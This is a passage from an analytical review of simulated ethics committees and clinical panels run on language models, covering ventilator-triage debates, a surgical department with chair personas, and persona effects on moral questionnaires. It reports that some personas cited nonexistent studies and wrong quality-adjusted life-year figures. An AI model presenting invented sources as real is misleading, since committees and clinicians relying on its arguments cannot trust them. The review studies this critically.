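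Suppose, using invented numbers, that the consequentialist expects option 1 to save 24 of the 58 patients and option 2 to save 21. Among these patients, option 1 is better by three lives. But withdrawal might also lead to later deaths, because court cases take doctors off the wards, distressed nurses resign, and some sick people stay at home for fear of losing a ventilator. If the consequentialist expects four such deaths, option 2 is better by one life, but if it expects only two, option 1 is still better.

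The agent applies the same principle in all of these calculations, and a careful consequentialist would consider lawsuits, so the new vote doesn't mean that the agent abandoned its role. But the role doesn't specify the estimates that decide the vote. According to Zohny, the personas sometimes cited nonexistent studies and got figures wrong for quality-adjusted life years (a measure that combines how long people live with how healthy they are). A persona whose verdict depends on such figures can vote either way without any better information.

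Only one of the three added concerns, lawsuits, is clearly specific to the legal arbiter's role. The nurse sat on both panels and could have raised moral injury in either debate, and almost any member could have raised public trust.

The legal claim was also open to dispute. *Is withdrawing treatment really more problematic than withholding treatment?* (Cameron, Savulescu and Wilkinson, 2020) describes conflicting advice to British doctors in April 2020. The Medical Defence Union, which advises doctors on legal risk, told its members not to withdraw life-saving treatment that was in a patient's interests until a court had ruled this lawful. The British Medical Association considered it lawful to refuse treatment to one patient when another had higher priority. It saw no ethical difference between withdrawing and withholding treatment, but did not address whether there was a legal one.

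Cameron and colleagues point out that a doctor who withholds a ventilator from a new patient may face the same charge, homicide by omission, as a doctor who removes one from an existing patient. Either doctor might have a defence of necessity, which the Court of Appeal accepted in a case about separating conjoined twins when the operation would kill one of them. They leave the question unsettled and suggest that a court ruling might be prudent.

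A real lawyer could therefore have warned the panel that option 1 was legally risky, as the legal arbiter did. Treating options 1 and 4 as non-starters, which is how the blog post summarizes the arbiter's view, would have been harder to justify. A careful lawyer might have added that options 2 and 3 also carried some risk. If the consequentialist had counted possible lawsuits on both sides, the gap between the options would have been smaller.

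Ruling out withdrawal can also cause deaths, which should be included in the same calculation. Doctors who know they can't take a ventilator back may hesitate to give one to a patient with poor prospects, even while ventilators are still available. Cameron and colleagues give this as an argument against discouraging withdrawal.

### What one run of each panel can show

Suppose the new members had no effect, and each continuing agent picks its usual option 80% of the time and one alternative the other 20%. If the same panel meets twice, the chance that an agent picks its usual option in one meeting and the alternative in the other is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32.

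The chance that at least three of the four agents differ is then:

4 × 0.32³ × 0.68 + 0.32⁴ ≈ 0.10

So about one pair of identical panels in ten would produce at least as many changed votes as Zohny found. The answer depends heavily on how settled the agents are:

| How often each agent picks its usual option | Chance that one agent's two votes differ | Chance that at least three of four differ |
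|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% |
| 80% | 32% | 10% |
| 60% | 48% | 28% |

Three changed votes are good evidence that the new members mattered if o3 is very consistent in these roles, but weak evidence if it picks its usual option only 60% of the time. One run of each panel isn't enough to tell which row applies. As a rough comparison, two identical runs of the simulated surgical department in *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gave different rulings in 40% of cases when the chair had no persona, which falls between the last two rows.

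The calculation also assumes that the agents vary independently, which is doubtful in a debate. If one agent writes a persuasive paragraph about lawsuits in one run and leaves it out in the next, several votes could change together. In the extreme case where all four agents always switch together, the chance of at least three changes at 80% consistency is 32%, the same as the chance that a given agent changes.

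The details of the second debate make an effect of the new members more plausible than the vote count alone does. The legal arbiter argued against option 1, and the two agents that had supported option 1 in the first debate no longer did. Zohny attributes the nurse's new vote to the arbiter's account of the legal consequences, and the consequentialist mentioned lawsuits. But o3 can bring up lawsuits without a lawyer on the panel, and it might have done so in a rerun of the first debate. The reason a model gives for its vote may also not be what produced the vote.

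Even if the membership did matter, Zohny replaced two members at once, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the arrivals from that of the departures. The arrivals are the more likely cause of the nurse's and the consequentialist's changes, since both departing members had supported option 2 and their absence would hardly push others towards it. The cause is less clear for the virtue ethicist, which voted with the deontologist in the second debate. Both held that once a patient is connected, duty and character forbid removing the ventilator for someone else's gain. The deontologist may have persuaded it, but it had also lost two allies who supported option 2, and it may simply waver between two similar policies.

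A better test would run ten debates per panel, which would take only 380 requests to the model. Each debate would need 19 if each turn takes one request, because six agents have three turns each and the neutral summary adds one more. If the nurse chose option 2 in two of the ten debates with the first panel and eight of the ten with the second, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time. Five debates per panel would probably be too few, because chance would produce a gap at least as large as one in five against four in five about 21% of the time. A third panel, with the legal arbiter in place of only one departing member, would help to separate the arbiter's effect from the deontologist's.

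### Whether the model favoured option 2 from the start

Option 2 received eight of the twelve ballots in the two debates. Zohny suggests that the underlying model, o3, may lean towards it. The option puts medical prognosis first and adds some fairness, which sounds like a reasonable compromise, and a model trained to give balanced answers might choose it under many different personas. If so, the agreement between the two panels would reflect o3's leaning more than the merits of the policy.

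*Simulating Ethics* does not control for o3's own preference among the four options. The simplest control would be to give o3 the case many times without a persona or a debate, varying the order of the options. If it chose option 2 in nearly every run, that preference would largely explain the panels' shared verdict. The votes for options 1 and 3 would then be more interesting, since the personas would have had to overcome the model's preference.

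Tests on other models make some lean plausible. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 invented cases about patients with rare diseases, each with two medically defensible options that put ethical values in conflict. All 11 models put justice ahead of the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm and the patient's wishes, and they mostly treated justice as equal shares. They favoured justice most when a committee was making the decision. They moved towards the patient's benefit when a doctor was in charge, and towards the patient's wishes when the patient was in charge.

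A panel voting on hospital policy is a committee setting, so a lottery might appeal to such models. However, Zhao and colleagues did not test o3, and option 2 uses the lottery only to break ties. Options 1 and 3 also allocate by prognosis, so even a strong preference for equal shares may not favour option 2 by much.

### How the panels compare with people

Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020) had already put almost the same question to the British public in *Which factors should be included in triage?*. They asked 763 people to imagine that they were intensive-care doctors with one ventilator and two patients. In some cases, one patient had been on the ventilator for two weeks without improving, and the other had just arrived with a better chance of survival. When the difference in survival chances was substantial, between 58% and 86% of respondents would have moved the ventilator to the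 new patient. Both simulated panels rejected policies that would allow this.

When the two patients' chances were 51% and 49%, support for moving the ventilator to the patient with the better chance dropped to 34%, and 37% preferred to toss a coin. When neither patient had a ventilator yet, about half chose the coin for a difference that small. These respondents might therefore have liked a policy that combined option 2's lottery for ties with option 1's provision for withdrawing treatment, but none of the four policies explicitly does so.

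Respondents were also willing to give health care workers some priority. No agent on either panel voted for option 4, which gives essential workers extra points, although option 2 slightly favours health service staff in ties.

The survey is an imperfect comparison because respondents answered alone, while the panels debated. In *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*, members of the public discussed ventilator withdrawal with each other. They were reluctant at first, but generally came to accept it when a patient was not getting significantly better and the ventilator might save someone else. Some still objected to it entirely.

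This does not make the panels wrong, since the public's view doesn't settle the ethics. The panels also weren't a sample of the public. Four of the six members of the first panel represented moral or religious traditions, and a panel with different traditions might have voted differently. Judging how faithfully the simulated nurse represents real ones would require asking intensive-care nurses to read the same four policies and explain their choices, preferably before and after hearing from a lawyer.

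Even then, Zohny expects simulated panels to differ from real committees. The personas are more consistent than people. A real nurse may believe in saving the most lives and still be unable to disconnect a patient whose family is outside the door. Real committees also have hierarchies, tempers and members who say little because a senior colleague has already spoken, and a debate in text has none of these. The persona files are stylized descriptions of theories and professions, and Zohny suggests a form of peer review to check whether they represent those views fairly.

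### The defence of simulated panels as maps of arguments

Most of these objections assume that the panel is meant to predict a real committee's decision or find the right answer. Zohny rejects both aims. The blog post describes ADEPT as a "controlled laboratory for moral reasoning", meant to show where values conflict in a disagreement and which arguments decide the outcome.

Some of the weaknesses matter much less if the transcripts are used to map the arguments. A consequentialist agent that never wavers is a poor imitation of a person, but it makes the consequentialist case easy to find and compare with the alternatives. It also hardly matters which option wins. A hospital committee that read both transcripts before its own meeting would learn that withdrawal is the main point of dispute, that it might harm staff as well as patients, and that the legal position needs checking. The committee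 could also notice that option 2 needs a sentence on withdrawal.

In *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, Rountree and Gastil (2026) defend simulated deliberation more generally on similar grounds. They want simulations to support human judgement rather than replace it, and propose using them to train discussion facilitators and to advise on policy when there is little time to consult. A trainee facilitator can practise on a simulated argument about ventilators even if no real group would argue in quite that way.

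A single run is enough to establish that someone can make a given argument, because the argument is in the transcript for readers to assess. Establishing that an argument is missing takes more runs, since even if nobody on the first panel mentioned lawsuits, someone might in a second run of that panel. Claims about which arguments change a panel's decision are causal, so they need the same repeated runs as claims about votes.

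Invented sources also remain a problem. A reader can evaluate the argument that withdrawal is unfair to disabled patients without trusting the agent that made it, but has to know the law to evaluate the argument that withdrawal is illegal. Citing a study that doesn't exist can make a weak argument look strong. Zohny proposes connecting the personas to web search or legal databases, and letting a human ethicist or clinician join the debate to check facts.

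The map also depends on who chooses the panel. Zohny gives the example of an indigenous health advocate, without whom the panel might never raise certain injustices. Users can only add viewpoints they think of, so a committee that has overlooked a group of patients may well leave that group off the simulated panel too. Zohny would like tools that suggest missing viewpoints.

It is also unclear whether mapping the arguments requires a panel. Prompting o3 once for the strongest arguments for and against each policy from eight named viewpoints might produce everything in the two transcripts. A debate could still add something, because answering a specific objection may produce a reply that a list would omit. To test this, ethicists could mark the distinct, sound arguments in several transcripts and several lists of similar length, without knowing which were which.

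## A simulated surgical department in which only the chair's instructions changed

Zohny's two panels met once each and the agents wrote every argument afresh, so a changed vote could have many causes. In October 2026, Bai and colleagues ran an experiment with far fewer possible causes. Seven agents, simulating a spine surgery department, discussed the same 20 patients repeatedly. The researchers changed only the instructions to the chair, who makes the final decision, and to the chair's deputy. An autocratic chair decided to operate at once in 93% of runs, a chair with no persona in 57%, and an avoidant chair in 2%.

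The experiment simulates a surgical department rather than an ethics committee, and its personas describe the chair's behaviour rather than their knowledge. But it includes a control without the persona and repeated runs of every version, both of which are missing from Mirror and ADEPT.

### How the department meets

All 20 patients have degenerative cervical myelopathy, a condition in which wear in the neck squeezes the spinal cord. It can make the hands clumsy and walking unsteady. For mild cases, guidelines accept either surgery or supervised rehabilitation, and surgeons in different countries treat the condition differently, so a chair's temperament could affect the choice of treatment.

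The cases come from published case reports. Because such reports usually include what the doctors did, a language model deleted the decision and everything after it, and a program checked that the model had only cut text. The remaining records have a median length of about 220 words. In reality, 17 of the patients had surgery, two had it after a delay and one never had it. Bai and colleagues don't treat these outcomes as correct answers, so the experiment can show how far a persona moves a decision, but not whether the decision gets better or worse.

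The agents speak in a fixed order:

| Stage | Who speaks | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Resident, radiologist | History, examination and imaging |
| Risks | Neurologist, anaesthetist, rehabilitation physician | Warning signs, risks of anaesthesia, the prospects of treatment without surgery |
| Negotiation | Deputy, rehabilitation physician | Options, objections and questions for the chair |
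| Ruling | Chair | The decision |

The chair can order surgery now, order more tests first, choose treatment without surgery, postpone the decision, or answer that it is still undecided. If it is undecided, the negotiation and the ruling run once more.

### Replaying the evidence

The program generated the statements from the first two stages once for each patient and copied them word for word into all 360 runs, so every chair read the same evidence about a given patient. If it had generated new statements for each run, the neurologist might have called a finding serious in one run and minor in the next. If the chair then operated only in the second run, either the persona or the neurologist's statement could have been responsible. With the statements fixed, any remaining difference comes from the new instructions or from the model's randomness, and repeated runs show how large the randomness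 is.

Human departments can't run this experiment, because the same doctors can't discuss the same patient for the first time under four different chairs. Other simulations can make this kind of comparison. For example, in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, Kwak (2026) generated a team's first answers once and reused them under several leadership styles.

Replay also puts a consultative chair at a disadvantage, since its influence should come from listening to others. In one run, a chair instructed to consult junior colleagues asked the resident and the radiologist for their opinions. Neither replied, because both speak only in the first stage. Only the deputy and the rehabilitation physician can react to the chair, and only if there is another round.

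### The four chairs

The neutral chair's prompt says only that it may run the meeting as it sees fit. It is still the department director, so this control removes the personality and keeps the job. Bai and colleagues wrote each of the other three personas twice, once as rules of conduct and once as traits of character:

| Persona | Rules of conduct | Traits alone |
|---|---|---|
| Consultative | Ask at least two junior colleagues for an opinion, revise the plan when an objection has merit, include a backup plan | Open and warm, comfortable with being wrong, slow to bring things to a close |
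| Autocratic | Rule quickly, reject objections briskly, keep the plan short, never change the conclusion | Needs to be right, trusts experience over the literature, stops weighing evidence after forming a view |
| Avoidant | Magnify every risk, seek more evidence, move the decision onto the family, prefer treatment without surgery | Anxious, afraid of complaints, thinks first about who will take the blame |

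The neutral chair and the three rule-based chairs each ruled on every patient three times, for a total of 240 runs. The three trait-based chairs each ruled on every patient twice, for another 120 runs.

The deputy's prompt changed along with the chair's, so the results reflect both changes. In the rules version, a deputy facing the autocratic chair has to offer a single safe option and soften its disagreement. The deputy's average number of objections fell from 3.4 per run to 1.0 under the autocratic chair, and this drop may explain some of the rush to surgery. But the one option this deputy offers is supposed to be the conservative one, which should have pulled the chair away from surgery. Changing only the chair's prompt would show how much the deputy contributed.

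### An operation now or an operation later

These are the results for the personas written as rules:

| | Neutral | Consultative | Autocratic | Avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate now | 57% | 52% | 93% | 2% |
| More tests first | 42% | 48% | 7% | 95% |
| Treatment without surgery | 2% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Surgery planned, now or later | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Chair judges that surgery is indicated | 93% | 90% | 98% | 53% |

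The autocratic chair chose immediate surgery more often than the neutral chair in 13 cases. In the other seven, both chairs chose it in all three runs, so the rate could not rise. The avoidant chair chose it less often than the neutral chair in 17 cases. In the other three, the neutral chair never chose it, so the rate could not fall. The consultative persona had no detectable effect. Its rate was higher than the neutral chair's in five cases and lower in nine.

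Changing the chair's instructions hardly affected whether the plan was to operate eventually. The autocratic and avoidant chairs mostly disagreed about whether to operate now or after further tests, such as another scan. Even the avoidant chair, whose rules told it to prefer non-surgical treatment, chose it in only two of 60 runs. It usually ordered tests instead.

Still, the "surgery planned" category is broad, covering every run in which the chair operated, judged surgery to be indicated or recorded that the tests would lead to surgery. It includes one run in which the consultative chair planned to operate if a new scan showed certain changes and otherwise to try treatment without surgery, because the chair recorded surgery as the expected outcome. The avoidant chair, in the last row of the table, considered surgery to be indicated in only about half of its rulings, which is also hard to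 describe as a change of timing alone.

The choice of patients limited what the personas could change. Nineteen of the 20 patients had surgery in real life, and the neutral chair planned surgery in every run, so the autocratic chair could not increase the number of planned operations. Patients who mostly didn't need surgery would be a better test of whether an autocratic chair plans unnecessary operations.

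Research ethics committees have similar intermediate decisions. The Kyrgyz committee, for example, often gave provisional approval but never rejected an application at first review. If a cautious persona affected a simulated ethics committee in the same way, it would turn outright approvals into requests for changes or more information, and rejections might stay near zero. A researcher who compared only rejection rates would miss the effect.

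### A second model and new wording

The discussion agents in the main experiment, including the chair, ran on DeepSeek's V4 Pro model, except for the radiologist, which ran on a model from OpenAI. To check that the results didn't depend on one model or one choice of words, Bai and colleagues repeated the test on ten of the cases. They once gave the chair and deputy the OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and once kept the original model but reworded all the rules. The table gives the share of runs in which the chair operated now:

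| | Neutral | Consultative | Autocratic | Avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, same ten cases | 60% | 60% | 97% | 3% |
| Second model | 50% | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| Reworded rules | 50% | 30% | 100% | 0% |

The autocratic and avoidant effects persisted after both changes. In every row, these two chairs' rates differ by at least 80 points, while changing the model moved each chair's rate by 3 to 20 points. For these two models, a few lines about the chair's conduct affected the rate more than which company's model played the chair.

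Each percentage in the lower two rows comes from ten runs, so one different ruling would change it by ten points. The consultative chair operated less often than the neutral chair in both replications. This may mean that consultation makes the model a little more cautious, but ten runs are too few to establish that.

### Why three matching runs can mean little

The neutral chair, which had no persona, gave the same ruling in all three runs for only half of the patients, compared with 85% for the autocratic chair and 90% for the avoidant chair. Some clinical AI systems treat agreement between repeated runs as a sign of reliability. By that standard, either persona would make the chair much more reliable.

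But a chair who paid no attention to the patient could score almost as well. Imagine one who picks at random, choosing surgery now 93% of the time and more tests 7% of the time. Three runs match if all of them give surgery or all of them give tests:

0.93³ + 0.07³ ≈ 0.80

A random chair with a 57/43 split would match much less often:

0.57³ + 0.43³ ≈ 0.26

The same method works for any number of options: cube the share of each one and add the results. Bai and colleagues used the exact counts and all the options, and compared the result with the agreement they observed:

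| Chair | All three runs agree | Expected by chance | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 25% | 0.31 |
| Consultative | 40% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Autocratic | 85% | 81% | 0.20 |
| Avoidant | 90% | 86% | 0.31 |

The neutral chair scored 25 points above chance, while the autocratic and avoidant chairs scored only about 4 points above it. Those two were more consistent mostly because they gave nearly everyone the same answer.

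Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, is a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, give its general form:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance and negative when it is worse.

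Fleiss' version counts pairs of ratings, not whole sets of three. Three runs of a case form three pairs. If all three rulings match, every pair agrees, and if they split two to one, one pair in three agrees. The neutral chair's runs all matched in ten cases, split two to one in nine, and gave three different rulings in one. The observed agreement is therefore (10 + 9 × ⅓ + 0) / 20, or 0.65. For pairs, the agreement expected by chance is the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.495. This gives:

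κ = (0.65 − 0.495) / (1 − 0.495) ≈ 0.31

For the autocratic chair, 90% of pairs agreed, but 87.6% would have agreed by chance, and kappa comes to only about 0.20.

Twenty cases are too few to estimate these values precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the neutral chair's kappa runs from 0.02 to 0.58, so the personas may have raised or lowered reliability without the experiment detecting it. Kappa is also hard to interpret when nearly all the answers are the same. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when almost all of their shared answers were "yes", but 0.77 in an altered version of the data with the same number of agreements and an even mix of "yes" and "no". A low kappa is therefore weak evidence of carelessness when a chair gives nearly the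 same answer every time. Bai and colleagues put more weight on the direct comparison with chance.

The autocratic chair's decisions varied for only three patients, the same three for whom the neutral chair never chose immediate surgery, so its choices were not random. The persona seems to have lowered the threshold for immediate surgery but kept the patients in roughly the same order, so only the weakest candidates were still near the threshold.

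One case shows how this consistency can hide uncertainty. A 75-year-old man's walking and balance had been getting worse for two years. A neck scan showed pressure on his spinal cord, and a brain scan suggested hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid that can cause the same symptoms. The neutral chair chose surgery in one run, more tests in another and treatment without surgery in the third. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation all three times and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. His real doctors also performed that operation, but his walking continued to get worse over the following year, and they eventually treated the hydrocephalus with a shunt, a tube that drains the fluid. That doesn't prove the operation was a mistake. But a reader who saw only the autocratic chair's three identical rulings would not have known that the cause of his symptoms was still in question, which the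 neutral chair's differing rulings might have revealed.

Chance agreement is just as important for simulated ethics committees, and it depends on how a researcher groups the decisions. Suppose a program read no applications and drew its decisions at random in the proportions of the Kyrgyz committee's first reviews. Three runs would all match about 25% of the time if outright and provisional approval count as different decisions, and about 94% of the time if both count as approval. A developer could report either figure for the same program.

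### Obeying rules and playing a character

Some of the behaviour in the rules version is obedience to instructions. The avoidant chair was instructed to move the decision onto the family, and it involved the family in 78% of runs, compared with none for the neutral chair. The autocratic chair's rules discouraged elaborate backup plans, and the share of its plans that had one fell from 98% to 40%. Its rules also included a sample reply to objections, which said that treatment without surgery would only waste time, so a domineering character is hardly needed to explain why it chose surgery.

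The trait-only prompts were meant to remove this kind of help. They don't mention treatment, tests, the family or the procedure of the meeting, and Bai and colleagues banned words including "surgery", "delay" and "consent". Any effect on those things has to come from what the model infers about how a person with those traits would act.

Quite a lot of the effect remained. The autocratic traits raised the rate of immediate surgery by 21 points, which is 57% of the 37-point rise under the rules. The avoidant traits lowered it by 42 points, or 76% of the 55-point drop. Other behaviour mostly disappeared:

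| Chair and behaviour | Neutral | Rules | Traits alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic: operates now | 57% | 93% | 77.5% |
| Autocratic: tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autocratic: warning signs left unaddressed | 50% | 72% | 50% |
| Autocratic: plan includes a backup | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant: orders tests first | 42% | 95% | 82.5% |
| Avoidant: tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
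| Avoidant: involves the family in the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

Traits alone changed how soon the chair committed itself and, for the avoidant chair, how much it checked first. They did not make the chair ignore warning signs, drop the backup plan or hand the decision to the family. This is surprising in places. The autocratic description says outright that the chair tends to stop weighing evidence after forming a view, yet this chair left no more warning signs unaddressed than the neutral one did. (The DeepSeek model that played the chair also judged how the chair had handled each sign, without knowing which persona was in use. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with it on 91% of the signs in a sample of runs.)

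Bai and colleagues point out that each of the missing behaviours would break a norm of clinical practice. They suggest that alignment training, which teaches models to behave helpfully and safely, may suppress bad conduct unless a prompt names it. Repeating the experiment with models that have had less alignment training would test this.

The set-up may also have made warning signs harder to overlook, because before each ruling the program gave the chair a list of those that could change the decision. In the rules version, every kind of chair acted on at least three-quarters of them. The avoidant chair's wish to share responsibility didn't specify with whom, so it could have turned to its colleagues instead of the family, but the trait-only avoidant chair didn't turn to its colleagues more often either.

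The distinction between rules and traits isn't perfectly clear. The consultative chair is described as finding it hard to bring things to a close, and it averaged 1.45 rounds of negotiation, compared with 1.07 for the neutral chair. That description is of a trait, but a model could follow it much like an instruction to take longer.

Real ethics committee members can be hasty, and some overlook problems or leave awkward decisions to others. If the surgical department result also holds for simulated ethics committees, a persona that describes such a member's character will produce the haste but not the negligence, and the simulated committee will be more conscientious than the real one. Researchers could write the negligence into the rules, but then they would be measuring how well the model follows those rules.

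### What carries over to the chair of an ethics committee

The simulated chair has more formal power than most real ones because it decides alone. The chair of a US board can't overrule the majority at a full meeting. The closest real equivalent is a chair who handles an expedited review alone. A simulated chair in that position could easily show the same shift between acting now and asking for more information. Mirror's secretary agent is also worth testing because it writes the final report.

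Real chairs also have influence that doesn't depend on formal power. In *The Silent Majority* (2012), Candilis, Lidz and colleagues studied board meetings at eight leading US medical centres and found that the chair and the primary reviewers contributed substantially to the discussion, while other members contributed little. In *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members* (2023), one member said "Different chairs, different methods", and some described the chair as quite influential.

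A real chair who opens the meeting by calling a study harmless may discourage others from objecting. Bai and colleagues could not test this kind of influence, because their chair speaks last. Kwak's experiment comes closer, since its leaders steered the discussion and the program combined the team's answers in the same way whatever the leadership style. The three styles differed in how often a team stuck to its first majority answer, but accuracy hardly changed, rising above that of the initial vote in only two of 36 combinations of style, model and type of task. The tasks, which included general knowledge and social norms, had accepted answers, while ethics committees often face questions without them. Even so, the contrast with the surgical department suggests that a chair's persona matters most when the chair also makes the decision.

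Bai and colleagues predict that, if human departments behave like the simulated one, a chair's style will affect the number of tests and the waiting time more than the number of patients due for surgery. Researchers could look for the same pattern in ethics committees by comparing requests for changes and time to approval under different chairs. US boards should have some of the necessary records, because HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires their minutes to include the vote, the reasons for requiring changes and a summary of any controversial issues.

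These results do not show that a model will notice different problems when a prompt calls it a lawyer or a bioethicist. "Autocratic" and "avoidant" describe how readily a chair acts, and immediate surgery measures that directly. A professional title is supposed to bring knowledge and a habit of looking for certain kinds of problem, and it may affect the verdict much less. For example, Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues (2026), in *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, found that specialist roles on a simulated tumour board changed GPT-5's language but not its decisions.

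The method, however, would work for professional roles too. For the invented sleep-app study, a researcher could generate the reviews of five committee members once and replay them to a sixth agent, which would add any problems they had missed. In some runs the sixth agent would be a lawyer, in others an untitled reviewer with the lawyer's checklist, and in others an untitled reviewer without it. If only the lawyer asked who pays when a teenager is injured, the title would have added something the checklist did not. The sixth agent has to speak last because any reply to it would be newly generated and would differ from run to run.

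## How assigned characters shift answers to moral questions

Bai and colleagues measured how a chair's character changed a medical decision. Other researchers have asked models moral questions directly, changing either the character the model plays or the person in the case who has to decide. These experiments resemble a committee's work less, but they cover more models and far more characters.

### One questionnaire, a hundred characters

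In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard instrument in moral psychology. It has 30 questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5. For half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to deciding what is right. For the rest, they rate how far they agree with a statement, such as that it can never be right to kill a human being. Each question belongs to one of five foundations: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity.

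Fifteen models from six families (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Llama) answered every question ten times as each of 100 characters, which took 30,000 requests per model. The temperature was 0.1, as in Mirror. The researchers sent the questions one at a time so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

They then calculated two quantities. Robustness (R) describes how steady the answers are within one character, and susceptibility (S) describes how far they move from one character to another:

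R = 1 / (average of σ over all characters and questions)

S = average of τ over all questions

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ten ratings that one character gives to one question. To get τ, the researchers average each character's ten ratings for a question and take the standard deviation of those 100 averages.

In a hypothetical test with one question, two characters and four runs per character, a soldier gives the ratings 4, 4, 5 and 4, and an artist gives 1, 1, 2 and 1. Each set has a standard deviation of 0.5, so R is 1/0.5, or 2. The averages are 4.25 and 1.25, each 1.5 from their midpoint, so S is 1.5.

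The table shows five of the 15 models. The last column divides the spread between characters by the spread between runs.

| Model | R | Spread between runs (1/R) | S | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 10 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 8.5 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 2.3 |

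Robustness varied much more between models than susceptibility did. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was about 152% for robustness and 13% for susceptibility. The robustness figure is high partly because the formula takes a reciprocal, which stretches the differences between very steady models. It would still be about 75% if calculated from the spread between runs instead.

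Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale). Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, when each company shapes its model's behaviour, and that susceptibility comes mainly from the text all models learn from. This is plausible but not established, because families also differ in their initial training. Family also accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, which could be a real effect or chance, given that there were only 15 models.

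### What this means for choosing a panel's model

A panel's designer can use robustness to work out how many runs are needed. Measuring a character's average rating on a typical question with a standard error of 0.1 would take about nine runs with Grok 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures apply only at a low temperature. In the five GPT models tested across a range of temperatures, robustness fell quickly as the temperature rose, although the models' ranking by robustness stayed the same.

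A model can answer consistently in an assigned role without accurately representing the people who hold that role. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models 50 clinical dilemmas ten times each and told them to answer as an experienced physician. Most models nearly always repeated their choice, even at a temperature of 1.0 and in cases that divided real physicians. Running such a model ten times as "a physician" is therefore more like asking one physician ten times than asking ten physicians once.

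Susceptibility is less useful for choosing between models because the highest score is only 1.6 times the lowest. If personas barely change a panel's moral ratings, switching to another of these models probably won't help much. It's also unclear whether a high score is desirable, because the benchmark has no answers from human soldiers or artists to show whether a character moved the ratings by the right amount.

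Characters changed the answers least on harm and fairness, the two moral foundations closest to an ethics committee's work on risks to participants and their fair selection. Averaged over the 15 models, susceptibility was 0.63 for harm and 0.55 for fairness, but about 0.91 for loyalty, authority and purity. One reason may be that the models already rated harm and fairness above 4 out of 5 on average without a character, which left little room for those ratings to rise.

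The 100 characters also came from a general collection, not from a list of committee seats. A lawyer and a bioethicist may differ less from each other than two characters from that collection do.

### Naming a committee as the decision-maker

Zhao and colleagues gave their models rare-disease cases that mention who has to decide, but no character to play. A program classified these decision-makers as committees (59.6%), medical teams (17.8%) or individuals (22.6%). Each model answered each case once, without seeing the ethical values that the researchers had attached to the two options.

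The type of decision-maker had the strongest association with the value chosen. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.50 for the type of decision-maker, 0.21 for the type of patient (such as an adult deciding for themselves or a child with a proxy), 0.18 for the patient's age and 0.07 for which model answered.

The researchers also calculated odds ratios for three GPT models, with committee cases as the baseline. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

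| Value chosen | Medical team | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's wishes | 3.72 (2.11–6.59) | 5.71 (3.41–9.56) |
| Patient's benefit | 3.46 (1.25–9.59) | 4.23 (1.57–11.40) |
| Avoiding harm | 1.83 (0.77–4.38) | 1.26 (0.57–2.81) |

An odds ratio of 5.71 is large. At that ratio, a model that followed the patient's wishes in a third of committee cases would follow them in about 74% of individual cases.

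Nobody tested the same case with different decision-makers. Committees, medical teams and individuals appeared in different cases with different options. Nearly all the cases with a justice option were committee cases. In cases with that option, the three GPT models gave 324 answers for committees, 27 for medical teams and 6 for individuals.

This alone can produce a high Cramér's V. For example, 100 committee cases might all offer a choice between justice and the patient's wishes, while 100 individual cases all offer a choice between the patient's wishes and avoiding harm. A program that chose by coin toss would have a V of about 0.71, because it could choose justice only in the committee cases.

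The odds ratios avoid this problem because each uses only the cases in which the value was available, but they don't account for which value it was weighed against. Suppose a model prefers the patient's wishes to justice 30% of the time and to the patient's benefit 70% of the time, whoever decides. If committee cases all involved the first conflict and individual cases all involved the second, the odds ratio would be (0.7/0.3) / (0.3/0.7), or about 5.4. That is close to the reported figure, even though the decision-maker has no effect in this example.

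The results fit this explanation fairly well. The models favoured justice over the patient's wishes, and the patient's wishes over the patient's benefit. Avoiding harm, which was never set against justice in the final cases, is the only value in the table without a clear effect, but its confidence intervals are too wide to rule one out. The intervals for the other two values are probably too narrow, because the calculation treated three very similar models' answers to the same cases as independent.

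The "individual" category is also ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues interpret it as patients making their own decisions, but their sorting rules also include individual doctors, such as a neurologist or a surgeon.

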